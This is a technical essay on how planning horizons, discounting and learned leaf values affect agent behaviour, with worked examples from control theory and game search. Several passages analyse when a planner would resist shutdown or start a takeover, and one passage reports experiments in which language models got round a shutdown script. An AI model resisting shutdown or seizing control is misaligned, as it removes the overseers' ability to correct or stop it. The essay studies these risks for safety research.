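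$$P = \frac{1}{H}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}$$

because the first step earns ½ on average, and the best of n random rewards averages n/(n+1).

| Lookahead depth | 2 options | 9 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| H = 2 | 58% | 70% | 75% |
| H = 10 | 65% | 86% | 94% |
| No limit | 67% | 90% | 99% |

A discounting agent with no cut-off gets exactly the same percentages if its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), equals H. Only the fully greedy planner has no bias against shutdown, and a planner with H = 10 already has most of the bias of one with no cut-off.

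A horizon limit and discounting give different results when the options are further away. If ten states in a row come before the choice of 100 options, the planner with H = 10 can't plan past the row, and its chance of preferring the room falls to 50 per cent. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the chance is still 67 per cent. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive to seek distant options but not nearby ones. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws a similar distinction for discounting, suggesting that greedier agents might tend to gather short-term power and more patient agents long-term power.

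Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real agents from results of this type. In his main counterexample, the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. Either the danger is easy to fix, or a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. The table above has the same weakness, since giving the shutdown side more states than the room would reverse its figures.

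He also objects to the shuffling. Someone who would help an old lady across the road and would hate to rob her isn't merely lucky that these two values are not swapped, and adding more crimes to the list of options doesn't make that person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, granting that designers usually try to specify good rewards but noting that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. I think the theorems and the table show which way a longer horizon pushes, but not how likely any actual system is to resist being switched off.

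Experiments on shutdown have not varied the planning horizon. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the most thorough of them. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A separate team at Google DeepMind tested three leading models and eliminated the behaviour by telling them exactly how to comply.

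Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of this, and that the tests are weak evidence about catastrophes. The tests still bear on the horizon argument, because resisting shutdown let the models answer only a few more maths questions. If a model does resist for the sake of its task, a payoff a few steps away may be enough.

### Harm inside the window and harm beyond it

Even a perfectly enforced horizon does not prevent harm that fits within it, and a very capable system might do great damage within hours. In the takeover example, H = 50 was safe only because the takeover took 50 steps. If a more capable agent could do it in 10, it would have 40 steps left to benefit, and the takeover would be worthwhile for any R above 1.25. The safe depth therefore depends on how quickly the agent can get things done, so a depth that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor.

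Other harm falls beyond the planner's horizon. Suppose a factory controller saves 1 point a year by dumping waste that will reach the drinking water ten years later, causing a loss of 5 points. With H = 10 and no leaf value, it dumps every year, however large the later loss. Replanning doesn't help, because by the time the damage from one year's waste falls within the horizon, the controller can no longer prevent it. A discounting controller won't dump if γ is above about 0.85, and a larger loss would lower that threshold.

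This means safety does not rise or fall steadily as the horizon shortens. An agent with exactly the right goals does best with a long horizon. Shortening it makes things worse at first, because the agent uses up resources that people will need later. At some point the trend should reverse, because the agent becomes too short-sighted to do anything very destructive. That point depends on the agent's abilities. Some harms persist however short the horizon is; the factory controller, for example, dumps its waste at H = 1 just as it does at H = 10.

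*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* also criticizes what it calls time-limited myopia for relying on a time parameter "that we have no idea how to estimate". If the limit is too low, the system may not be capable enough to compete, and if it is too high, the system may deceive. The post instead proposes an agent with no time limit that chooses as though its actions could not influence any other decision-maker, including its own later self. This blocks deception in the post's examples, but it severely limits the agent, which would see no point in asking a person to open a door.

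### Does useful work need a long horizon?

People often want results that take months or years, such as a profitable company, and a developer who offers only short-sighted systems may lose customers to one whose systems plan further ahead. Safety training also has to cover consequences far in the future. In an excerpt from his report, Carlsmith points out that a developer who trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. The developer also wouldn't accept a model that finished a short task by poisoning the next century's drinking water.

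He nevertheless argues that systems with short-term goals could do much of the research needed to make AI safe. They could write papers under supervision, run brief experiments, look for bugs in code and try to break other systems' security. People would think through the long-term effects themselves, which is also the natural remedy for what the factory controller misses.

Carlsmith argues that a short-sighted AI could also help with more ambitious work, because a person may be able to recognise a good plan without being able to produce one. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests the next step and cares only about the reward for that suggestion. If the person can reliably tell good steps from bad ones, the AI's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that really do lead to the billion. The long-term direction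 comes from the person's judgement, and the AI has no long-term stake in the outcome. If the person judges badly, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but fail, rather than plans for a takeover. A later section discusses the difficulties of choosing a short-sighted system's rewards in this way.

The example is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the AI isn't powerful enough to seize control of its own reward. Carlsmith lists further reasons for doubt. The most important tasks may be too hard for people to check. Developers may try and fail to give a system only short-term goals. Somebody could turn a powerful short-sighted system into a long-term one fairly easily, for instance by running it inside a program that pursues a distant goal. The approach may also lose out to training long-horizon systems directly. He thinks people might well train such systems anyway, and that these would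 be more at risk of scheming.

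## What does a planner lose, or gain, by looking less far ahead?

Shortening a planner's horizon for safety can make it better or worse at its job. A planner that looks too few steps ahead can lose a chess game or let a machine run out of control. But long plans built on unreliable predictions also go wrong, and in those cases a shorter horizon can give better results.

### Delaying a loss until the search can't reach it

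The best-known problem with searching to a fixed depth in computer chess is the *horizon effect*, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner named in the 1970s. A program that is about to lose a piece may find moves that delay the loss until just after the last position its search reaches. The evaluator then scores a position in which the loss hasn't happened yet, so the program plays the delaying move as though it prevented the loss.

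Suppose a program searches four half-moves deep (two moves of its own and two replies), counts a pawn as 1 point and a bishop as 3, and has a bishop that can't escape. If the program does nothing to delay the loss, the opponent captures the bishop on the fourth half-move, for a score of −3. If the program first attacks the opponent's queen with a pawn, the opponent has to take the pawn and can't capture the bishop until the sixth half-move. The search reaches only the lost pawn and returns −1, so the program gives up the pawn. On its next turn it has the same choice and gives up another. When the delaying moves run out, it loses the bishop as well and is 5 points down instead of 3.

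Searching deeper doesn't necessarily help. Searching six half-moves ahead, the program would find that one sacrifice fails to save the bishop, but two in a row would push the capture to the eighth half-move and score −2, still better than −3. Chess programmers usually let the search continue past its limit while captures are pending. According to Bertsekas, AlphaZero similarly plays unsettled positions out a little further before scoring them. He also reports a common belief that long lookahead contributes more to the strength of AlphaZero and later chess programs than their trained evaluators do, which would mean that a shallow limit gives up a lot in chess.

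### A controller that lets its error double

Model predictive control has a version of the same problem. Let x be a machine's distance from where it should be, and u the correction that the controller applies. The next error x′ and the cost of each step are

$$x' = 2x + u, \qquad \text{cost} = x^2 + u^2$$

Without correction, the error doubles at every step. The controller adds up the cost over H steps, with no discounting and no leaf value.

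With H = 1, the controller applies no correction (u = 0), because a correction is penalized immediately but reduces only the next error, which lies outside the window. The error therefore doubles.

With H = 2, the last correction in the plan is zero for the same reason, so the controller only has to choose the first. It minimises u² + (2x + u)² by setting u = −x, which makes the next error 2x − x = x. Replanning gives the same correction every time, so the error stays at x.

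With H = 3, the two steps after the first correction add three times the square of the remaining error to the objective. The controller therefore minimises u² + 3(2x + u)², which gives u = −1.5x, so the error halves at every step.

In general, if the cheapest plan of H steps costs P_H x², then P₀ = 0 and

$$P_H = 1 + \frac{4P_{H-1}}{1+P_{H-1}}, \qquad x' = \frac{2x}{1+P_{H-1}}$$

| Lookahead depth | Next error | Total cost over all time, starting at x = 1 |
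|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 2x | infinite |
| H = 2 | x | infinite |
| H = 3 | 0.5x | 4.333 |
| H = 4 | 0.4x | 4.238 |
| No limit | 0.38x | 4.236 |

A planner limited to a horizon of H = 4 does almost as well as one with no limit. At H = 3 it is only about 2 per cent worse than the best possible, but at H = 2 it fails completely.

The result for H = 3 depends on replanning. Starting from an error of 1, the three-step plan reduces the error to 0.5, holds it there for a step, and then applies no correction, so the error returns to 1. A controller that carried out the whole plan before making a new one would repeat this cycle every three steps, but the receding-horizon controller replans before it reaches the uncorrected step.

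Discounting can destabilise the same machine. Suppose the controller looks ahead without limit but discounts by γ. The best plan then costs Px², where

$$P = 1 + \frac{4\gamma P}{1+\gamma P}, \qquad x' = \frac{2x}{1+\gamma P}$$

The error shrinks only if γP is greater than 1, which requires γ to be greater than 1/3. At γ = 0.9, each step reduces the error to 42 per cent of its previous size. At γ = 0.3, the error grows by about 8 per cent a step, but this policy still minimises the controller's discounted cost, because the weights fall faster than the costs rise and the discounted total stays finite. Bertsekas defines a stable policy as one whose total cost is finite from every state, so this policy would count as stable even though the error grows. He warns that the definition may not be meaningful with discounting.

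A second kind of failure appears when the machine has hard limits. Suppose the correction can't exceed 1 in either direction and the error must stay within 10. At an error of 1, the strongest correction only holds the error steady (2 − 1 = 1), and beyond 1 the error grows whatever the controller does. A controller with H = 1 that starts at 0.9 applies no correction, and the error grows to 1.8, 3.6 and then 7.2. Even the strongest correction would then lead to 13.4, so the optimisation has no solution. Control engineers call this a loss of *feasibility*. The controller's first choice made it unavoidable, three steps before the problem became visible. Similarly, a driver who can see only 50 metres of road may already be going too fast to stop when an obstacle comes into view.

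One remedy Bertsekas describes is to work out beforehand the states from which the controller can always stay safe, and to forbid the others. In the example, the permitted range would shrink from 10 to 1. Working out these states can take a lot of computation, so designers sometimes replace the hard limit with a penalty that rises steeply near it.

### Keeping a short window stable

The oldest fix is a *terminal constraint*, which requires every plan to end at the target. In the example, even H = 1 then works, because the controller must choose u = −2x, which removes the error in one move. The total cost from x = 1 is 5. With H = 2, the error falls to a third of its previous value at each step, and the total cost is 4.25, close to the lowest possible.

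The reason is that, after the first action, the planner can keep the rest of the old plan and add one step of staying at the target, which has zero cost. If the model is accurate, this extended plan obeys all the limits, and its cost is lower than the old plan's by the cost of the step just taken. The new plan's cost is no higher than the extended plan's, so the planned cost falls until the machine reaches the target.

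The drawback is that some starting points no longer have any valid plan. If the controller can't correct by more than 1 per step, it can reach the target within H steps only from an error of at most 1 − 2^(−H), which is 0.5 for H = 1 and 0.875 for H = 3. A longer window widens this range, but a machine with an error of 0.95 needs a window of at least five steps.

A *terminal cost*, the control engineers' leaf value, is gentler because it lets a plan end anywhere, at a price. Bertsekas gives a condition that makes the resulting controller stable. Let J̃(x) be the terminal cost, g(x,u) the cost of one step and f(x,u) the next state. Without discounting, the condition is

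$$\tilde J(x) \;\ge\; \min_u \big[\, g(x,u) + \tilde J(f(x,u)) \,\big] \quad \text{for every } x$$

The penalty for stopping at any state must be at least the penalty for taking one more good step plus the penalty for stopping at the next state. A leaf value of zero fails this test because every step carries a positive penalty unless the machine is already at the target.

The cost of running any stable policy passes the test, even if the policy is crude. In the example, the policy that removes the whole error in one move costs 5x². A controller with H = 1 that uses 5x² as its terminal cost cuts the error to a third at each step. Bertsekas notes that computing such costs during operation can take a lot of simulation, which is one reason engineers now train neural networks to supply them.

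The remaining option is to use neither and make the window long enough. The control theorist Lars Grüne and his co-authors developed much of the theory for this case. It starts from an upper limit on the total cost of bringing the machine to its target. In the example, the lowest-cost plan for any given length has a total cost of at most 4.24x². If the plan has 100 steps, at least one of them must have a cost of no more than 0.0424x², so at that step the error is at most about a fifth of its starting size. A long plan therefore brings the machine near the target even though it isn't required to end there.

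The horizon a controller needs for stability depends on the machine and the cost function. In the example, H = 3 is sufficient. If corrections are penalized ten times as heavily, the controller needs H = 4, and if they are penalized a hundred times as heavily, it needs H = 6, because a heavier penalty favors postponing them. A safety rule that set the same horizon for every system would therefore leave some controllers unstable.

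### Why a planner with a poor model can look too far ahead

These losses are calculated for a planner whose model is right. But a planner usually estimates its model from data, and each extra step of lookahead is another chance to rely on a mistake in the model. Suppose a bridge is closed half the time, but a robot has found it open on both of its crossings. The robot's model will treat the bridge as always open, and a robot that plans far ahead may choose a route that depends on it. Searching more plans makes this worse, because the plan with the highest estimated value is often one that the model overrates. Machine-learning researchers call this *overfitting*.

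Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) made the argument precise for discounting in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They distinguish the problem's own discount factor, γ_eval, which is used to evaluate the agent's performance, from the planner's discount factor, γ. The designer can set γ lower than γ_eval.

They count the policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy (barring ties), which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The number never falls as γ rises, because any policy that is optimal at a low γ is also optimal at a higher γ under a different model, in which the state sometimes stays the same for a step. When γ is close enough to 1, many policies can be optimal. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can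 be. A low γ therefore leaves the planner fewer policies to choose from, which makes it less likely that random errors in the data will lead it to a bad one.

If the data contain n samples of each action in each state, the loss from planning with the estimated model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

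Here R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The left-hand term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it is zero when γ equals γ_eval. The right-hand term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ is usually an intermediate value, and it rises as n grows.

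The formula is a poor guide to the size of the effect because its bound can exceed the largest possible loss. With γ_eval = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can lose more than 100 points. But for 10 states, 2 actions, 1,000 samples of each state-action pair and δ = 0.05, the bound at γ = 0.9 is already above 100.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, again with γ_eval = 0.99. For each problem they collected data sets of 5 to 50 short runs of random actions, estimated a model from each set, and planned with different values of γ. As γ increased, the loss fell and then rose. On average the best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of roughly three steps, compared with 100 for the problem itself. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate against data held back from the model, did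 nearly as well as the best fixed value for each amount of data.

Random problems probably make short horizons look better than they are, though. From any state, an action could lead to five of the ten states, so no reward was far away, and the problems contained no long chains of steps with a reward only at the end.

Jiang and colleagues also tested depth itself in RockSample, a standard test problem in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks with unreliable sensors. Their planner was UCT, a search method that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It had an accurate model of the world but could sample only a small part of the tree of possible futures, so its estimates were still rough. With 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations, a medium depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. Episodes of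 this task usually last hundreds of steps, but the depths tested went no higher than about 20.

### Noisy sensors, outside events and battery prices

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) studies agents that can't see the full state. Above a certain value of γ, called the Blackwell discount factor, the best policy stops changing, so raising γ further only increases exposure to model error. In 10,000 random problems with 10 states, this value tended to fall as the researchers merged more states into the same observation. An agent that couldn't tell any of the states apart lost nothing by planning with γ = 0. Even when agents could see every state, planning with γ = 0 and a perfect model reduced performance by only a few per cent on average, which supports the suspicion that looking ahead matters little in random problems.

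They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with γ between 0 and 0.98. With perfect sensors, the highest γ was best. With moderate noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise, no value worked. These agents don't search ahead when they act, so the test varied how much later rewards count in training, not how many steps a planner simulates.

*Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) deals with events that the agent can't influence, such as patients arriving at a hospital during a pandemic. It assumes that the agent's model of everything else is accurate. Its bound on the loss from model error is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), to the error in the model of these events, and to how much the events matter. The bound is zero for an agent with γ = 0, which never uses the model's forecast.

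In their main test, the cart earned extra reward on one side of the track. The rewarded side stayed the same in some runs and changed on nine steps out of ten in others, but the agents' model always assumed that it would stay the same. When that assumption was true, agents with higher γ did better because they left the safe middle for the rewarded side. When it was false, long-range planning sometimes failed catastrophically. The right horizon depended on the situation as well as on the agent, which suggests that a planner should look less far ahead only where its model is weak.

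*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* studies a controller that buys and sells electricity for a battery. The controller plans a fixed number of hours ahead without discounting and replans whenever a new price forecast arrives. The researchers used synthetic prices and forecasts, and increased the forecast errors in stages. For a battery that takes four hours to charge, with prices modelled on the Estonian day-ahead market, the most profitable planning window was 26 hours when forecasts were almost perfect. It fell to 19 hours with roughly the errors of real day-ahead forecasts, 8 hours with errors three times as large, and 5 hours with errors ten times as large.

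With perfect forecasts, revenue levels off as the window gets longer, so a window that is too long only wastes computing time. With poor forecasts, revenue can fall once the window passes its best length. It fell by 4.2 and 6.3 per cent in two examples with errors three times the day-ahead level. For a four-hour battery trading on less variable prices, the drop reached 30 per cent even with errors at the day-ahead level. The exact best window lengths are less reliable, because many revenue curves are nearly flat around the peak. The controller also gave no value to electricity left in the battery when the window ended, so a different leaf value might have changed which windows did best.

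Only the battery study and the RockSample test varied the lookahead depth. The other experiments varied γ, so their results may not carry over exactly to depth limits. The two methods agree at H = 1 and γ = 0, since both planners take the best immediate reward and never use the model's predictions about later states. At intermediate settings, a cut-off ignores errors beyond its window, whereas discounting only reduces their influence.

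A short horizon's protection against model error also matters less as models improve. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the best γ rose with more data, and in the battery study, better forecasts usually made longer windows worthwhile. A developer who chose a short horizon because the model was poor would have a commercial reason to lengthen it once the model improved. By then the system would also be more capable, and the safety argument for a short horizon would be stronger.

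### When deeper search plays worse

In some games a deeper search leads to worse moves even though the program knows the rules perfectly. Researchers discovered this *lookahead pathology* in the early 1980s, and it surprised them because deeper search had reliably improved chess programs.

The standard example of deeper search leading to worse play is board splitting, a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl invented. Two players start with a square board covered at random with 0s and 1s. One player cuts the board into vertical strips and keeps one, then the other cuts that strip horizontally and keeps one piece. They take turns until one square is left, and the player who cuts horizontally wins if it holds a 1. Counting the 1s on a board is a fairly accurate way to judge who is ahead, but on large enough boards, a program that used this count chose worse moves when it searched deeper.

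Searching deeper can lead to worse decisions because of how the search combines its estimates. Suppose a player has ten moves, all of them losing, and the evaluator mistakes a losing position for a winning one 10 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one move looks like a win is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Because the program picks the move with the highest score, it tends to choose moves the evaluator has overrated, and this can happen again at every level of the tree. Deeper search helps only if the evaluator is accurate enough at deeper positions to make up for this. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, written in the 1980s) cites Pearl's result that the evaluator's accuracy would have to improve by more than 50 per cent with each level.

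Pearl suggested that ordinary games avoid the problem because many of their lines end early, in checkmate for example, and a finished game has an exact score. Board splitting has no early endings, so Abramson changed the evaluator to recognise patterns that guarantee a win, such as a full row of 1s for the horizontal player. Otherwise it counted 1s as before. He ran 100 random games for each setting, with one player looking only at its next moves and the other searching to various depths. The pathology disappeared in every case where deeper search had hurt the original program. On a smaller board, where the pathology had never appeared, the deep searcher won 90 games with the new evaluator and 66 with the old one.

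*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that Dana Nau and colleagues later found this pathology to be worst in games with many possible moves per turn, little resemblance between neighbouring positions, and an evaluator that gives only a few different scores. Real games rarely combine these features, although certain parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah do. Other researchers have found it in single-agent problems such as path-finding.

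Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether more searching can worsen the choices of UCT, the search method from the RockSample test. They generated 500 artificial games for each combination of settings, varying how often a move other than the best one turns a winning position into a losing one. They gave the search between 10 and 100,000 iterations, so they controlled its computing budget directly and its depth only indirectly. When every move other than the best one lost a winning position, more searching eventually made the program's choices worse under all the settings they tried. When nine in ten did, this happened mainly in games with many possible moves per turn and when the search spread its effort widely. When only half did, it almost never happened.

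UCT scores a move by averaging the results below it. Far enough down the tree, good and bad moves lead to similar proportions of winning positions, so a search that spreads widely averages away the difference. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens even with a perfect evaluator if every wrong move is a blunder and the search explores extremely widely. In their experiments, additional search often led to worse choices even when the search explored far less widely than the proof assumes. Ordinary minimax search, which doesn't average, also made worse choices when it searched deeper in the less forgiving games.

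They measured the same blunder rate in chess, using the Stockfish engine as the judge, and found it was above 90 per cent in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the positions they sampled. This may not mean that chess has the same problem, because the rate varies from position to position in chess but is constant in their artificial games. They didn't test whether UCT gets worse with more searching in chess or any other real game, and they advise anyone who uses it to plot decision quality against search effort before relying on more search.

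## How do value estimates at the leaves bring the far future back?

In the previous section, the error of a controller that looked one step ahead doubled at every step. With a terminal cost of 5x², the same controller cut the error to a third at each step. Its depth had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the leaf value. If the leaf value equals the optimal value function V*, a planner of any depth chooses the same actions as one that looks ahead without limit.

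### Why exact leaf values make depth irrelevant

The proof uses only the Bellman equation. In the current state s₀, with next state s₁,

$$V^*(s_0) = \max_{a_0}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma V^*(s_1)\,\big]$$

The same equation holds at s₁, where V*(s₁) is the maximum over a₁ of r(s₁,a₁) + γV*(s₂). Substituting this for V*(s₁) gives

$$V^*(s_0) = \max_{a_0,\,a_1}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 V^*(s_2)\,\big]$$

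The two maximisations merge into one because the first reward doesn't depend on a₁. Repeating the substitution until H rewards stand in the sum gives

$$V^*(s_0) = \max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\Big[\,\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^H V^*(s_H)\Big]$$

A planner of depth H that uses V* as its leaf value maximises the right-hand side, so its best plan is worth exactly as much as the unlimited planner's.

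The two planners also agree on the first action. If the planner takes a₀ first and then chooses the other H − 1 actions as well as it can, the same argument, started from s₁, shows that those remaining steps and their leaf value are together worth V*(s₁). The planner's score for a₀ is therefore r(s₀,a₀) + γV*(s₁), whatever H is, and the unlimited planner ranks actions by the same score. Unless two actions tie for the best score, both planners take the same one, and they agree again when they replan from the next state.

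If chance affects the next state, the scores become averages over possible outcomes, and the planner must let its later actions depend on what has happened. A planner that commits to one fixed sequence of H actions undervalues situations in which it could react, so it can choose the wrong action even with V* at its leaves. This problem doesn't arise at H = 1, because there are no later actions to fix.

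Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) add two conditions in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*. The search, the weight on the leaf value and the definition of V* must all use the same discount factor, and V* must account for every limit that applies after the horizon. Otherwise the short search solves a different problem from the long one.

An exact leaf value also prevents the changes of plan that a receding horizon normally causes. Reiter and colleagues note that the best policy for a fixed-length problem generally varies with time unless the terminal cost is V*. In the cash-in game, where the prize grows by a point at each step, a planner with H = 3, equal weights and no leaf value waited forever. With γ = 0.85 and V* at its leaves, a planner with H = 1 waits until step 5 and collects 6 points, as the discounting planner with no horizon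 limit does.

Using V* at the leaves removes the safety advantage of the cut-off. In the takeover example, where an agent could give up 50 steps of work to earn R points a step afterwards instead of 1, a planner with H = 50 and no leaf value kept working however large R was. With γ = 0.9 and V* at its leaves, it starts the takeover once R is above about 194, the same threshold as for an agent with no cut-off. This is true even at H = 1, although the takeover earns nothing for 50 steps. The search doesn't reach the later reward, but V* includes it, so being one step into the takeover already has a higher value than not having started.

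Exact leaf values also let a planner account for harm beyond its horizon. The factory controller dumped waste every year because the damage came ten years later. With exact leaf values and γ = 0.9, it would stop if its state included the waste in the ground, because losing 5 points in ten years counts as losing 1.74 points today, and dumping saves only 1.

### Lookahead as one step of Newton's method

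Nobody has the exact V* for an interesting problem, so what matters in practice is how a planner behaves when its leaf value is only roughly right. The unstable machine from the previous section is simple enough to give the whole answer. Its error x changes to x′ = 2x + u after a correction u, each step costs x² + u², and nothing is discounted. Give a controller with H = 1 the leaf value Kx². It minimises u² + K(2x + u)², which leads to

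$$u = -\frac{2K}{1+K}\,x, \qquad x' = \frac{2}{1+K}\,x$$

| Leaf coefficient K | Next error | Total cost over all time, starting at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x | infinite |
| 1 | x | infinite |
| 2 | 0.67x | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5x | 4.333 |
| 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236 | 0.38x | 4.236 |
| 5 | 0.33x | 4.250 |
| 10 | 0.18x | 4.453 |

The exact coefficient is the positive solution of the Bellman equation for this machine, K = 1 + 4K/(1 + K), which is 2 + √5, or about 4.24. With that leaf value, the one-step controller shrinks the error to 38 per cent of its previous size at every step and achieves the lowest possible total cost. Even a coefficient of 10, more than twice the right one, raises the total cost by only 5 per cent. With a coefficient of 1 or below, however, the controller never brings the error down.

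Adding a step of search has the same effect as replacing the leaf coefficient K with 1 + 4K/(1 + K). Starting from K = 0, this gives 1, 3 and 4, so searching two, three or four steps with no leaf value is the same as searching one step with a leaf coefficient of 1, 3 or 4. These are the controllers in the previous section that held the error steady, halved it and cut it to 40 per cent.

Bertsekas uses Newton's method to explain why a rough leaf value works so well. The method solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent line at a starting guess, then solving the resulting linear equation. The curve here is 1 + 4K/(1 + K). At K = 3 it has height 4 and slope 1/4, so the tangent line gives K = 4 + (K − 3)/4, whose solution is 4.333. This equals the total cost of the controller whose leaf coefficient is 3.

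The match has a geometric explanation. For any fixed rule u = Lx, the cost coefficient satisfies K = 1 + L² + (2 + L)²K, and the right side is a straight line in K. At each K, the curve has the height of the lowest such line. A one-step planner chooses the rule whose line is lowest at the planner's leaf coefficient, so that line touches the curve there. The rule's true cost coefficient is the K at which the line's height equals K.

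Near the solution, Newton's method roughly squares the error at each step. A leaf coefficient of 3 is wrong by 1.24 and raises the total cost by about 0.10, while a coefficient of 5 is wrong by 0.76 and raises it by about 0.014. Bertsekas argues that the same reasoning applies to general problems with arbitrary states and actions. Only the first step of a search acts as the Newton step. The later steps improve its starting point, so designers can simplify them. Bertsekas warns, however, that discarding moves at the first step can seriously harm the result. Programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play, often do this.

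The method can fail if the leaf value is too far from V*, as with K below 1 in the table. If the neural network supplying the leaf value is too small to represent V* well, one-step lookahead will probably fail however much data the designers collect. They can then use a larger network or search deeper. With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, a deep enough search finds the best policy whatever the leaf values are.

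A depth limit may not keep a system short-sighted, because the Newton step is applied to the Bellman equation of the unlimited-horizon problem. Each extra step of search moves a rough estimate of the far future closer to the true one, so a planner with a short search usually behaves more far-sightedly than its leaf value alone would suggest.

### What an error at the leaves can cost

If the model is accurate, a general guarantee requires only a bound ε on how far each leaf value is from V*.

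The leaf value has weight γ^H in the score of a plan, so the error changes the score of each first action by at most γ^H ε. A worse action can look better than the best one only if errors raise its score or lower the other's, and the true gap between them is then at most 2γ^H ε. Replanning can repeat this mistake at every later step. Adding up the possible losses, each with its discount, gives

$$2\gamma^H\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) \;=\; \frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

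With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values run from 0 to 100. To guarantee a total loss of no more than 1 point, the planner needs these depths:

| Largest leaf error ε | Depth needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 917 steps |
| 10 | 757 steps |
| 1 | 528 steps |
| 0.1 | 299 steps |
| 0.01 | 69 steps |
| 0.005 or less | 1 step |

The planner in the first row has no information about the leaves, so it scores them all at 50. Giving every leaf the same score has the same effect as giving them all zero, so this planner needs a search depth of 917, the same as the earlier search with no leaf values. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the leaf values reduces the required search depth by 229 steps. At γ = 0.9 the reduction would be only 22 steps, because a lower γ shrinks the influence of the leaf values faster as the search gets deeper.

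Engineers rarely know ε, since they would need V* to measure it. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) offers a partial solution for agents that can't see the full state. If an agent has an upper and a lower estimate of V* that are never more than ε apart, looking ahead with either one loses at most ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ). The gap between two known estimates is easier to measure than the distance from an estimate to the unknown V*. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the analysis to H steps with an imperfect model and an optimiser that doesn't always find the best plan. It aims to show that looking H steps ahead is less affected by certain errors than taking the best single step.

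These guarantees cover the worst case and are usually pessimistic. The unstable machine has γ = 1, for which the formula gives no bound, yet its controller tolerates large leaf errors. Where the formula applies, it limits how far the planner can fall short of the unlimited one, which is a problem for anyone who wants the planner to stay short-sighted.

In the takeover example, now with γ = 0.99 and R = 3, taking over is worth about 181.5 points and staying on the job is worth 100, so an agent that never takes over loses 81.5. With H = 10 and leaf values accurate to within 0.4 points, the planner's loss can't exceed about 72. It must therefore take over at some point, even though its search covers only a fifth of the time the takeover needs. Real leaf values are seldom that accurate, and with larger errors the formula doesn't show whether the planner will take over.

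### How far different leaf values reach

If a search of H steps ends in an accurate estimate of the value of the next M steps, the planner takes H + M steps into account. For a learned leaf value, M depends on the horizon used in its training. If the search gives full weight to every step and the leaf value was trained with a discount factor γ_V, the weights on all future steps add up to H + 1/(1 − γ_V). With γ_V = 0.99, cutting the search from five steps to one reduces this total only from 105 to 101.

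| Leaf value | Where the number comes from | How far the planner looks in total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | H steps |
| Hand-written | A designer's rule, such as a count of chess pieces | As far as the rule's author looked |
| Rollout | A simulation of a fixed policy for M steps | H + M steps, if the policy behaves as simulated |
| Route planner's tree | A search backwards from the goal | All the way to the goal |
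| Learned | Training with a discount factor γ_V | Roughly H + 1/(1 − γ_V), or without limit if γ_V = 1 |

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) traces the use of such estimates in game programs back to 1950, when Alan Turing's chess algorithm looked two moves ahead and Claude Shannon wrote at length about evaluation functions for chess. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program learned its evaluations by playing against itself. A hand-written rule has no stated horizon, but even a crude one can contain information about the distant future. In chess, a bishop counts as 3 points because players have found that an extra bishop tends to win games, often dozens of moves later.

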